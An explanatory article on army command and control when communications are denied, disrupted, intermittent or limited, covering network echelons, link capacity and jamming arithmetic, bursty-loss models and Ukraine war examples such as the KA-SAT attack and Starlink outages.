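# Army command and control under denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited communications (DDIL)

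## What does DDIL mean, and what does an army need its network for?

Command and control (C2) is how a commander directs a military force by making decisions, giving orders, following what happens and adjusting. Armies now do much of this over radios, satellite terminals and computers in the field, which together make up the tactical network. DDIL (denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited communications) is the condition in which that network works badly or not at all. An enemy may be jamming it (transmitting radio energy to keep receivers from picking out the intended signal), a hill may block the signal, or the unit may have switched off its own radios to stay hidden.

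Each letter of DDIL describes a problem that a soldier at a handset or screen would notice. Denied means there is no link, so nobody answers and the map stops updating. Disrupted means the link exists but is failing. Words drop out of speech, files arrive damaged, and software built for office networks works poorly. *Effective C2 Comms to the Tactical Edge* (Rohrer, 2018) lists disconnection, timeouts and repeated login requests as what users experience when ordinary internet protocols run over bad wireless links. An intermittent link comes and goes, so messages arrive in clumps, some of them old. A limited link may be steady but is too slow for the task, so a channel that is limited for video can be ample for text. The boundaries between the four conditions are not sharp, and a unit can meet all of them in a day.

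Official texts expand the acronym differently, but the differences matter little. The U.S. Army's *Army Unified Network Plan 2.0* (2025) uses "denied, disrupted, intermittent, and limited bandwidth". *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) uses "degraded" instead of "disrupted". A 2009 briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff used an older form, DIL, for "disconnected, intermittent, low bandwidth".

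*Denied, Degraded, Disrupted* (Coffey, Rousseau and Mudge, 2018) uses a related but different term, the "denied, degraded and disrupted space operational environment" (D3SOE), which means interference with anything an army gets from satellites. That includes navigation signals and reconnaissance as well as communications, so a unit that has lost GPS is in a D3SOE even if every radio works. A standard American infantry brigade is heavily exposed to such interference, with more than 2,500 items of space-enabled equipment by the paper's count.

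### The chain of command and its map

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a core doctrine manual, defines command and control (C2) as the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over forces in accomplishing a mission. Madison and colleagues define command as deciding and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback and information. Control depends more on the network than command does. A commander can give a good order face to face, without a radio, but will not learn that a bridge is down or that a company has stopped unless someone reports it.

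Armies organize their units in levels, or echelons. A platoon is a few dozen soldiers, usually under a lieutenant. Several platoons make a company, and above the company come the battalion, the brigade, the division and the corps, which can have tens of thousands of soldiers. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Department of Defense Information Network Operations* (2019) describes a network with two tiers joined by gateways. In the lower tier, which reaches down to the team leader, platoons and companies mainly use single-channel radios. In the upper tier, brigades, divisions and corps have satellite and line-of-sight links with much higher throughput. The forward units, at what soldiers call the tactical edge, therefore see the most but have the least capacity to send that information on.

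Commanders and their staffs work from command posts, the headquarters where they receive and interpret reports, write orders and coordinate with neighbouring units. Much of this work centres on the common operating picture ("common operational picture" in American doctrine), a shared map of the positions and status of friendly and enemy forces. Each headquarters tailors its own view, but all the views draw on common data, so a brigade and its battalions can discuss the same situation.

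The picture depends on the reports behind it. According to U.S. Army doctrine, delay, enemy deception and incorrect reporting can make all or part of it wrong. Under the same doctrine, command posts go back to paper maps and overlays when the network fails. The manual also quotes the British general J.F.C. Fuller on what happens when the front and the headquarters lose touch: "two battles will be fought", a mythical one at headquarters and an actual one at the front.

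### What travels over the network

An army's network mainly carries voice, position reports, calls for fire (requests for artillery or other weapons to hit a target), orders, imagery and logistics data. These differ greatly in size. Ignoring overhead, a radio channel that carries 16,000 bits a second can send a 100-byte position report in a twentieth of a second, but a five-megabyte photograph takes about 42 minutes. Live video at a million bits a second would need more than sixty such channels at once.

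Size is only half the problem, because messages also spoil at different speeds. An analysis of military communications on The Republic of Agora (2023) draws the line by purpose. Controlling weapons and other effects demands the least possible delay. Commanding the force as a whole can bear long delay, but the picture must then be as complete as anyone can reasonably make it. Links that are both fast and high in capacity draw too much power for most tactical units, which therefore have to manage with links that are quick but thin. Applied to the six kinds of traffic, those rules give a rough ranking:

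| Traffic | Capacity it needs | Delay it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Low, but continuous while someone speaks | About a second before conversation breaks down |
| Position reports | Tiny per report; adds up over many units | A minute or so for moving units |
| Calls for fire | Small | Seconds if the target can move |
| Orders | Small as text, more with map overlays | Minutes in a fight, hours in planning |
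| Imagery | Large; live video is the heaviest load | Hours for planning, seconds for aiming |
| Logistics data | Small to moderate | Often hours |

The delay column leaves out a disagreement about how complete information needs to be. Under U.S. Army doctrine, staffs should send incomplete information early rather than complete information too late to matter. That is surely right for a call for fire, but less obviously right for the corps commander's picture of the battlefield, where half of today's reports may be more misleading than a full set from yesterday.

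Voice is more useful than the little bandwidth it uses suggests, because everyone on the channel hears it. The same manual gives an example from 17 January 1991, when the chief of staff of the American VII Corps radioed the corps commander that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds, before the corps commander gave any order, an aviation brigade commander who had been listening in reported that two Apache helicopter battalions were on alert. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment had already ordered a unit forward.

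Calls for fire used to be made mostly by voice, but they are increasingly sent as data. In February 2026 forward observers of the 25th Infantry Division sent a digital fire mission from an observation post in Hawaii, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge*. They used a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the programme that replaces the army's separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace with shared data. More data means more competition for the same low-bandwidth links. Network equipment can rank messages by type and importance and send the more urgent ones first, and it probably has to. Judd, Lorke and colleagues argue in *Upping the IQ of Army's Digital Communications* that tactical radios now carry more messages than soldiers and commanders can prioritise without automated help.

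NGC2 is also meant to let every echelon from soldier to corps run artificial intelligence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announcement. Much of that AI consists of learned systems, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience, such as an image recogniser or a language model. In command, armies mainly seek to use these systems to recognise targets in imagery, draft and compare plans, predict unit positions or equipment readiness, for example, and manage the network.

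### One missed report

*Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins, 2025) starts with a deliberately simple case. A platoon leader must radio the platoon's position to the commander every minute from a forward area with intermittent coverage, so some reports do not get through.

If a platoon reports its position every minute and the 10:01 report is lost, the commander's map shows the platoon's 10:00 position until the 10:02 report arrives. By then the platoon may be about 170 metres from its symbol if it is on foot at five kilometres an hour, or a kilometre away if it is in vehicles at 30 kilometres an hour. Staleness is the time since the newest information on the map was true at its source, and in this example it reaches two minutes at worst. Unless the software displays staleness, the commander cannot tell from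 the map whether a platoon has stayed in place or its reports have stopped arriving.

Whether this matters depends on who looks at the map in those two minutes. It makes no difference to a planner working on tomorrow's supply run, but an artillery officer checking for friendly troops near a target may see an empty field on the map where the platoon actually is.

When a unit stops reporting, uncertainty about its position grows quickly. After one minute, a platoon on foot could be anywhere within about 80 metres of its last reported position. After ten minutes, the radius is about 830 metres and the possible area is a hundred times larger, at just over two square kilometres.

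The platoon leader may not know this, because soldiers often do not realise that their radios are failing to get through, as Chan and colleagues point out. Problems can continue after the link returns. If a radio stored the 10:01 report and delivers it after the 10:02 one, software that ignores timestamps will show the platoon back at its 10:01 position.

The platoon could use another radio, or report to someone with a better connection who has the authority to receive its position. If the platoon is keeping silent on purpose, a machine-learning system could estimate its probable location from its last known position and likely movements, and draw an area on the map instead of a point. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it assumes the platoon is doing roughly what one would expect. The estimate will be least accurate when the platoon has run into something unexpected, which is when the commander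 most needs to know where it is.

### Fallbacks, and losses that a unit chooses

Armies agree on such fallbacks in advance in a PACE plan, which ranks the means of communication as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. When one becomes unusable, the unit moves to the next. The primary means of sending large volumes of data is usually a satellite link. Coffey and colleagues suggest falling back on other satellite systems, line-of-sight radio, landlines and finally runners. The last resort for tracking friendly units is a soldier plotting positions by hand.

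Each fallback in a PACE plan tends to carry less traffic than the method before it. A runner can deliver an order but cannot deliver a position every minute from each of forty platoons, so a useful plan settles which traffic to drop. The plan also depends on people at both ends noticing the failure and switching to the same fallback. Some newer designs try to avoid the switch. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a proponent who contrasts the "linear sequential" PACE plan with a mesh network, in which software splits up the data and sends it over several paths at once.

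A unit can prepare far better for a loss of communications that it expects. Some losses are planned, as when a unit stops transmitting so that the enemy cannot find it, or a drone flies behind a mountain with its route and tasks already loaded. Chan and colleagues argue that in such cases the commander has to delegate authority beforehand and the plan has to cover the time out of contact, including how the mission will continue. When the loss is unplanned, whether from enemy action, the environment or a technical fault, the unit also has to detect it.

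A scheduled shutdown is not necessarily a planned loss in this sense. As American combat operations in Iraq wound down in late 2011, the army shut down the strategic-level network that units had depended on for eight years and moved those units to the tactical network. Signal officers told AFCEA, a military communications association, that poor preparation caused near chaos and left some units disconnected during dangerous operations.

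### Two layers that can fail separately

Chan and colleagues picture a force as two networks, one resting on the other. The lower layer is technical: radios, routers and the links between them. The upper layer consists of command relations, such as who holds which information, who may decide what, and who deals with whom. The lower layer exists to support the upper one, but an army can sometimes repair command without repairing the radios.

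Suppose the platoon loses its data link for an afternoon. Its position reports stop, so the commander's map becomes less accurate. But if the commander has already told the platoon leader to choose the route and to call by voice on reaching the river, command continues, because the platoon still knows what to do and has the authority to do it. While the network is down, a commander can restore enough command for the mission by delegating a decision, routing reports through a neighbouring unit or replacing speech with short text messages.

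This claim rests on reasoning and has not yet been tested, since it comes from a concept paper. The first proposed experiment would begin to test it. A forward unit would find a target and request fire support, first over a fully working network, then with each element of DDIL added in turn, and then with remedies such as a PACE plan in place. Researchers would score the network and command separately to see whether command recovers even when communications have not.

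Command can also fail when the links work. The briefing *Mission Success* sorts military failures into cases where people "couldn't talk", because of destroyed equipment, enemy denial or too little bandwidth, and cases where they "didn't talk", because they lacked the will, knowledge or trust. It puts the Battle of Savo Island, fought off Guadalcanal in August 1942, in the second group, implying that better radios alone would not have saved the Allied cruisers.

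## What breaks or slows a battlefield link?

In an April 2025 paper, Hawkins and Chan sorted the causes of military link failures into adversarial, environmental, and systemic or technical. An enemy may jam a receiver or destroy a relay, a ridge or a storm may weaken the signal, or the army may overload or misconfigure its own network. Chan and colleagues later added policy, because a rule about who may share information with whom can also keep two units from communicating.

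Jamming, distance and terrain all affect how strong the wanted signal is compared with everything else that reaches the receiver.

### Signal, noise and distance

A receiver always picks up noise along with the signal, from other transmitters, machinery and the heat of its own electronics. If the signal is much stronger than the noise, the receiver can tell many slightly different signal levels apart, so each level can stand for several bits. As the noise gets closer to the signal in strength, neighbouring levels become harder to tell apart. The sender then has to use fewer levels or repeat data, both of which slow the link.

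Engineers give the ratio of signal power to noise power in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. At 20 dB the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at -10 dB the noise is ten times stronger. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that there is a maximum rate at which a channel can carry data with almost no errors:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the channel width in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number. For a 25 kHz channel with a ratio of 100 (20 dB), the limit is 25,000 × log2(101), or about 166,000 bits per second. The table also gives the shortest possible time to send a 10-megabyte image.

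| Signal-to-noise ratio | Shannon's limit | 10-megabyte image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 166 kbit/s | 8 minutes |
| 0 dB | 25 kbit/s | 53 minutes |
| -10 dB | 3.4 kbit/s | 6.5 hours |

Even with noise ten times stronger than the signal, the channel's theoretical limit is 3.4 kbit/s, enough for four 100-byte position reports a second. Jamming that blocks imagery can therefore leave enough capacity for text. A real radio, however, decodes nothing below a certain signal-to-noise ratio, and it can use a weak channel only if it can switch to a slower, more robust way of sending.

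Two American signal officers, Tom Gaines and Alex Suh, complain in an article for the Modern War Institute that their colleagues treat DDIL as all or nothing. Exercise controllers announce that all communications are down, and some staffs wait for that part of the scenario to end. Gaines and Suh want controllers to cut bandwidth or deny some channels instead, so that staffs have to choose what to send. According to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*, an emulator that the army used at its Ivy Mass exercise can simulate such effects across several networks.

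A radio signal weakens with distance because it spreads out as it travels. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Near the ground the loss is often steeper, and doubling the distance can leave only a sixteenth. A jammer's signal weakens in the same way, so whether it blocks the link depends on how far the receiver is from the jammer and from the transmitter.

Suppose a friendly sender and a jammer transmit with equal power in open space, and the jammer is 10 kilometres from the receiver. If the sender is 5 kilometres away, its signal arrives four times stronger than the jamming, and Shannon's limit for the 25 kHz channel is about 58 kbit/s. At 10 kilometres the limit is 25 kbit/s, and at 20 kilometres it is 8 kbit/s. (This ignores all other noise.)

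Jamming works at the receiver, as Frater and Ryan (2001) note in *Communications Electronic Warfare and the Digitised Battlefield*, so a link can fail in one direction but still work in the other. If a platoon is 10 kilometres in front of its headquarters, with a jammer 5 kilometres further on and all three again transmitting at equal power, the headquarters receives the platoon's signal at a bit more than twice the strength of the jamming. The platoon, however, receives the headquarters' signal at only a quarter of the jamming's strength. The platoon's reports may get through while the replies do not.

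The same arithmetic explains some of the simpler protective measures Frater and Ryan list, such as using directional antennas and placing a hill between the radio and the enemy. Each raises the wanted signal relative to the jamming. Frater and Ryan think every tactical unit should practise such measures, not only electronic warfare specialists.

### What radios and terminals carry in practice

In *Satellite and Ground Communication Systems*, Boyd (2017) gives the data rates of the main American systems of that time. In *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) measure a Rohde & Schwarz tactical radio in a laboratory and compare it with Wi-Fi equipment from the Portuguese army's network. The image times below follow from their figures.

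| Link | Data rate | 10-megabyte image |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical radio, as measured | 3.8 to 5.0 kbit/s | 4.4 to 5.8 hours |
| Shortwave radio, reaching thousands of kilometres | Up to 9.6 kbit/s | 2.3 hours |
| SINCGARS, a standard American voice radio | Up to 16 kbit/s | 83 minutes |
| EPLRS, a data radio the army was then retiring | Up to 57.6 kbit/s | 23 minutes |
| AEHF military satellite | Up to 8 Mbit/s | 10 seconds |
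| Wi-Fi, as measured | 25 to 29 Mbit/s | About 3 seconds |

The satellite can carry much more data than the ground radios, and by 2017 the army had built its command software around the satellite. According to Boyd, one of the army's main planning tools needed about 5 Mbit/s for 300 users, far more than any ground radio in the table could supply.

Links differ in delay as much as in capacity. A message and its reply took almost a second over the tactical radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested, against 5.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. Setting up a secure connection took about 16 seconds instead of 0.3. The radio could easily carry commands, which used only about 250 bit/s, but a single drone's telemetry needed about 32 kbit/s, more than six times the radio's capacity.

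Most messages cross several links, and the slowest one limits how fast the data arrives. *Sensitivity Analysis of Tactical Wireless Network Design Under Realistic Operational Constraints*, a 2026 study of networks with 10 to 50 nodes, therefore uses the weakest link's data rate as a key measure of performance. An image can reach a brigade by satellite in ten seconds and then take 83 minutes to reach a company over a 16 kbit/s radio.

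These rates all vary in the field. *Quantizing Radio Link Data Rates to Create Ever-Changing Network Conditions* (2020) lists movement, terrain, obstacles and the number of nodes among the factors that change a tactical link's speed.

### Adversarial causes beyond jamming

A jammed link usually recovers when the jammer stops or the unit finds another route, but a destroyed relay has to be replaced. If three battalions can reach one another only through a relay on a hill and a shell destroys it, the network splits into groups that can communicate internally but not with each other, which is called a partition. The radios seem to be working because soldiers can still reach everyone else in their own battalion.

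An army can create a weak point in its own network by managing it from one place. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes centralised management as a single point of failure under jamming, cyberattack or physical destruction.

A cyberattack can disrupt a link while leaving the radio signal strong, because it targets the software that uses the signal. DefenseScoop's *The defense sector confronts the growing convergence of cyber and kinetic domains* warns that software weaknesses could let an adversary paralyse tactical communications long before shooting starts. Australia's Air and Space Power Centre (2026) points out that an enemy once had to be near the country's air force operations to disrupt them. Defence data now flows through civilian networks, so an attacker can reach it from anywhere in the world.

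An enemy can also gain access to a link by capturing equipment. Radio encryption hides messages from outsiders, but it does not stop an enemy who has seized a drone's control station from sending commands through it. Rebolo and colleagues note that many commercial drones are even more exposed because they use a control protocol that has no encryption and does not check who sent a command.

Satellites concentrate the risk, since one AEHF satellite could serve up to 6,000 terminals and the constellation had only three satellites in 2017. Replacements were slow to arrive, and the first was launched in 2010, four years late. In 2007 China showed that it could destroy a satellite in low orbit, about 865 kilometres up. Communications satellites like AEHF orbit some forty times higher, and the evidence that China could hit one was much weaker. Boyd quotes a Pentagon report saying that a 2013 Chinese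 launch, which peaked above 30,000 kilometres, "could have been a test".

An army can also lose satellite service without any attack, because a commercial supplier in a neutral country might withdraw in wartime. According to Boyd, commercial companies carried up to 90% of American military satellite traffic. From 2012 to 2014 the Pentagon leased a Chinese satellite for its Africa command because no other available satellite had the right position and capacity. Boyd was writing before companies launched thousands of communications satellites into low orbit. Losing one satellite now matters less to a unit that can use those constellations, but the unit still depends on a commercial supplier.

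Satellites also supply the time. Many networks need their radios to agree on the time, for example so that each one transmits in its own slot. When radios lose the satellite signal, each relies on its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. A clock with an error of one part in a million is off by about 0.09 seconds after a day. The prototype that Rebolo and colleagues built discards messages with timestamps outside a 0.4-second window, to stop an enemy from resending recorded commands. After several days of drift, such a system could start rejecting genuine orders.

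### Environmental causes

*Resiliency by Retrograded Communication* (2020) explains that most tactical radio and satellite links need a nearly clear line of sight. Hills, buildings and trees can therefore disrupt them much as a jammer does. In American army tests, a high-capacity ground radio meant to replace lost satellite links reached 10 kilometres in open desert with the help of a relay tower, but only one kilometre in the dense woods of Fort Campbell, Kentucky.

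Many satellite links are harder to use at high latitudes because most military communications satellites are above the equator, so they appear lower in the sky the further north a unit goes. At Trondheim, in Norway, a terminal has to point only 16 degrees above the horizon, and Boyd calculates that an object 15 metres high would block the signal from 50 metres away. Further north, Norway's steep valley sides would force headquarters into open fields to get a connection. Beyond about 65 degrees latitude, ground units can't use most of these satellites.

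Weather and smoke also weaken signals. According to *Securing Heterogeneous Network (HetNet) Communications for Wildfire Management* (2025), heat, smoke and airborne particles from wildfires weaken radio and optical links and add background noise, and attackers may take advantage of a network in this state. Jamming that a link would survive on a clear day may therefore break it in bad weather.

Shortwave radio reaches beyond the line of sight by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. But the ionosphere is unsteady, and the quality of the link changes with it. Solar storms are a rarer danger that can damage satellites directly. Boyd cites an estimated 12% chance per decade of a storm as large as the one in 1859, which made telegraph equipment spark.

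### Systemic and technical causes

A link's users can also cause it to fail, even in good weather and with no enemy interference, most commonly through congestion. In laboratory tests by Rebolo and colleagues, a tactical radio delivered about 4.6 kbit/s when computers sent it 5 kbit/s. When they sent 15 kbit/s, it still delivered only about 5 kbit/s, and the variation in delay rose from about 0.05 seconds to more than 0.75 seconds. A staff that resends everything when the network is slow will therefore slow it further.

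Software can unintentionally create the same overload. *TACTICS* (2015), a European project on tactical networks, warned that the systems large headquarters use to link their applications need far more capacity than tactical radios have. Even well-designed software can work poorly over a slow link. Rebolo and colleagues could not get a usable result from TCP, the internet's standard method for reliable delivery, over their tactical radio. They suggest that the long delay caused the computers to treat data as lost and resend it until the connection collapsed.

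Misconfiguration and incompatible equipment are harder to see from the outside. Two radios with strong signals may hold different encryption keys, or an ally's system may use another message format. *Mission Success* also lists interoperability problems and security constraints among the reasons forces "couldn't talk". AFCEA reported another such case in Iraq in 2011, where the network shutdown was badly prepared. Signal officers there also blamed the army's reliance on contractors, who tended to leave too early.

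These causes get less attention than jamming, perhaps because they are less dramatic. They are also the ones an army can do the most to fix before a war starts.

### Silence by choice

A unit that stops transmitting to stay hidden is practising emission control. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* lists two other doctrinal aims for it, keeping friendly systems from interfering with each other and protecting a deception plan.

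Boyd considers being located much more dangerous than being jammed. Jamming stops a unit from communicating but does not reveal the unit's position. A direction finder measures the direction a transmission comes from, and the lines from two of them cross at the transmitter. Boyd estimates that two Russian direction finders 20 kilometres away could locate a radio to within 500 metres nine times out of ten. A 1987 American manual gave 1,500 metres at a similar range. A drone can then search the area for the exact position.

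Emission control can still allow a unit to transmit in short bursts, at lower power or with its signal aimed away from the enemy. During the Second World War, German submarine crews recorded their messages and played them back so fast that each transmission lasted a fraction of a second.

Reducing transmit power lowers a link's maximum data rate under Shannon's formula, and weak links lose a larger share of it. On a 25 kHz link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, cutting the power to a tenth lowers the limit from 166 to 86 kbit/s, or about half. At 0 dB, the same cut lowers it from 25 to 3.4 kbit/s. Units with strong links can therefore reduce power to be harder to detect and still communicate, while units with weak links may have to choose between transmitting at high power and not transmitting at all.

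Changing to a fallback radio does not solve the problem, since most fallbacks also emit, as Breaking Defense points out. A brigade that loses its satellites and moves its traffic to ground radios can even become easier to find. A satellite terminal sends a narrow beam upwards, which ground sensors have trouble picking up, but an ordinary radio sends its signal out across the battlefield.

Sources disagree about how much a unit needs to limit its transmissions. American officers who had been supporting Ukraine said in 2026 that an enemy can detect and target virtually every emission within minutes, DefenseScoop reported. Gaines and Suh argue in their Modern War Institute article that an enemy may own equipment that can locate any signal but not have it in the right place to use it, and that commanders who learn to fear every transmission become too timid. The officers' warning is persuasive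 for a front with as many sensors as Ukraine's. Elsewhere, Gaines and Suh seem right that the need for restraint depends on what equipment the enemy has nearby.

They would leave the decision to the commander, who has to weigh the danger to the unit against the needs of the mission. The Field Artillery Association's *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable* recommends that officers make part of this decision in advance, by planning how long a unit can transmit before it has to move. Radio silence alone may not hide a headquarters. The Cove's *If you emit, you die*, an Australian Army paper, argues that a brigade should control all the signatures that give its command posts away, not only radio.

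### Why the average loss rate misleads

Two links that each lose 70% of messages can affect command very differently, depending on whether the losses are scattered or come in long runs. Reports on network performance often give a single figure for loss, which doesn't show this pattern.

Suppose a platoon sends its position every minute and 30% of the reports arrive. If each report's chance of arriving is independent of the others, the probability that ten in a row fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the commander rarely waits more than ten minutes for an update.

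Radio losses are seldom independent, because their causes last. A vehicle behind a ridge at 10:01 is probably still there at 10:02. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez (2026), in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*, show how this works for a signal that drifts above and below the level a receiver needs. For a link that works half the time, an average outage lasts two minutes if the signal's strength in one minute is independent of its strength in the next. If the correlation between the two is 0.95, their formula gives an average of about ten minutes.

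The standard model of such a link is the Gilbert-Elliott model, originally developed for bursts of noise on telephone circuits. The link is always in either a good or a bad state. In the simplest version, which *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) uses, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. This version has only two parameters, the chance p that a good link turns bad at each step and the chance r that a bad link turns good. The average share of lost messages is p/(p + r), and the average outage lasts 1/r steps.

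If the platoon's outages average 20 minutes, r is 1/20, or 0.05. For 70% of reports to be lost overall, p has to be about 0.117, so good spells average between eight and nine minutes. The chance that ten reports in a row fail is 44%, which is the chance that the link is down for the first report (0.7) times the chance that it stays down for the next nine (0.95⁹).

| With 30% of reports arriving | Independent losses | Outages averaging 20 minutes |
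|---|---|---|
| Ten reports in a row fail | 3% | 44% |
| Thirty in a row fail | About 1 in 44,000 | 16% |
| Ten in a row arrive | About 1 in 170,000 | 10% |
| Average staleness just after a report is due | 2.3 minutes | 14 minutes |

A platoon walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 190 metres in 2.3 minutes and nearly 1.2 kilometres in 14 minutes. The bursty link also works for long stretches, so a commander may think the problem has gone away.

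If losses were independent, sending each report three times within the minute would get about two-thirds of the reports through instead of 30%. On the bursty link, all three copies would usually fall within the same outage. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tests for cooperating robots, found a smaller difference between independent and bursty losses. With 80% of messages lost, sending them redundantly raised the share of navigation points the robots reached from 10.0% to 21.9% when losses were independent, and from 8.3% to 17.5% when they came in bursts. With only 30 runs per condition, the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

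Test engineers can also get the model wrong. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that used its loss-rate setting as p, the chance of entering the bad state, so a setting of 1% meant an average loss of 2.78%. An earlier version left out the chance of leaving the bad state, which made its losses independent of one another.

The model is still a simplification because it assumes that an outage that has lasted 19 minutes is no more likely to end in the next minute than one that has just begun. *Towards Loss-Resilient Image Coding for Unstable Satellite Networks* (2025) uses the model for satellite links in bad weather, where that assumption may be reasonable. It is a poor assumption for a vehicle crossing a valley, whose driver can see how close the far side is, or for a platoon that has agreed to keep silent until noon.

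## What happened to forces that lost communications in recent wars?

The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence about armies losing communications than any other recent war. Russia and Ukraine both jam heavily, and both have lost satellite service without warning. Companies and journalists have established quite well when most of these outages happened. Figures for the harm they caused are much less reliable, because they usually come from one of the two armies.

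### From the Donbas to the march on Kyiv

Russian forces and the separatists they backed began jamming Ukrainian radios and satellite navigation when fighting broke out in the eastern Donbas region in 2014, long before the 2022 invasion. In November 2014, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported jamming of one of their drones. Many Ukrainian soldiers resorted to their own mobile phones, which kept them in touch but also helped Russian forces locate them.

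Accounts of those years rarely record how long a unit was out of contact, and they tend to blame jamming for losses that had several causes. In July 2014, rockets killed more than 30 Ukrainian soldiers near the village of Zelenopillya. Some Western analysts connect the strike with jamming, but working radios might not have saved the soldiers, who had parked close together within range of launchers across the Russian border.

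On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack cut users off from KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network that Ukrainian forces also used. Viasat, the network's operator, reported in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attackers entered through a virtual private network, which is supposed to give only authorised people remote access to a company's systems, as Aerospace America explains. They reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The satellite and Viasat's mobile service for governments kept working, according to BTW Media. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

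Sources disagree about how much the outage harmed Ukraine's military. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites a Reuters report in which the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications". In September 2022 Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that the satellite link had only been a backup to landlines. The military historian Lawrence Freedman (2026), in *Left in the dark*, still describes Ukraine as having relied on Viasat. Zhora's later version seems more likely, since neither he nor Viasat tied the outage to a particular military setback. Ukraine also quickly found a substitute in Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, whose first terminals arrived on 28 February, four days after the attack.

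The Russian army caused some of its own communication failures when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Russian Comms in Ukraine*, a March 2022 paper by Sam Cranny-Evans and Thomas Withington for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), described Russian troops talking over unencrypted radios and mobile phones. Anyone nearby with a cheap receiver could listen. Ukrainian intelligence intercepted a call near Kharkiv in which a Russian officer reported a general's death over an ordinary phone connection. Christo Grozev, then of the investigative group Bellingcat, said the army's secure phones needed the mobile network, and that Russian forces had destroyed the local masts.

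Russian jamming hampered Ukrainian air defences in the first days of the invasion, according to Bronk, Reynolds and Watling in RUSI's *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (2022). It also disrupted Russian units' own communications, so the Russian army cut back the jamming.

How much these failures contributed to the defeat outside Kyiv is unknown. The same columns also ran short of fuel and food, and many of their soldiers had learned of the invasion only hours before it began. A stranded column with a working radio can request fuel, but it will not get any if there is none to send.

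### Drones and guided shells under jamming

Most drones need a radio link for control and video, and many also need satellite navigation. RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022. Quadcopters survived about three flights on average, and only about a third of drone missions succeeded. In May 2023 Watling and Reynolds put Ukrainian losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month and estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. Both loss figures include drones lost to gunfire and accidents, so they are upper limits on losses to jamming.

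An Excalibur artillery shell uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates, so it needs no link to its crew, but a jammer can still drown out the GPS signal. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the shells were 70% effective when Ukraine first used them and 6% effective six weeks later. That drop would raise the number of shells needed for each hit from about 1.4 to about 17. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the rate had fallen below 10% over months and that Ukraine had stopped using the shells in 2023. The two accounts agree on the size of the decline but differ on how quickly it happened.

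Drone crews also avoided jamming by replacing radio with optical fibre. From 2024, Russian units and soon Ukrainian ones flew drones that unreel a fibre behind them to carry video and commands. Because the link doesn't use radio, jammers can't disrupt it and direction finders can't detect it. But the reel adds weight, the fibre can snag, and early models reached only about 10 to 20 kilometres.

Early in 2025 these drones helped Russia choke the main supply road into the part of its Kursk region that Ukraine held. This contributed to the Ukrainian withdrawal in March, as did attacks by Russian and North Korean infantry and a brief halt in US intelligence sharing with Ukraine.

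Fibre serves headquarters as well as drones. Freedman, quoting the news outlet Meduza, notes that before Russian command posts had Starlink, they extended civilian fibre networks to their forward positions and built chains of radio repeaters. The front has moved slowly for years, which gives soldiers time to lay and repair such lines. An army advancing 30 kilometres a day would outrun them, and units on Pacific islands hundreds of kilometres apart could not string field cable between them. Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to how well cables and couriers would work in either kind of campaign.

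### One software fault, the whole front

Starlink was unusually resistant to jamming. It withstood Russian jamming and espionage through three and a half years of war, according to The Independent's *Ukraine says Starlink's huge global outage hit military communications* (2025). The outage in the headline originated inside SpaceX, which operates Starlink.

At 22:41 on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. The outage lasted about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that a Starlink vice president blamed the failure of internal software that runs the core network. Users around the world lost service at the same time, so Ukrainian claims are not the only evidence of the outage.

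The evidence for the outage's military effects does come from them, and from Brovdi in particular. Brovdi wrote that crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, in a post quoted in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Other crews delayed their missions, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). None of these reports mentions lost ground or casualties. A shorter outage followed later that year. Brovdi said service was down at 07:28 and gradually returning by 08:02, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

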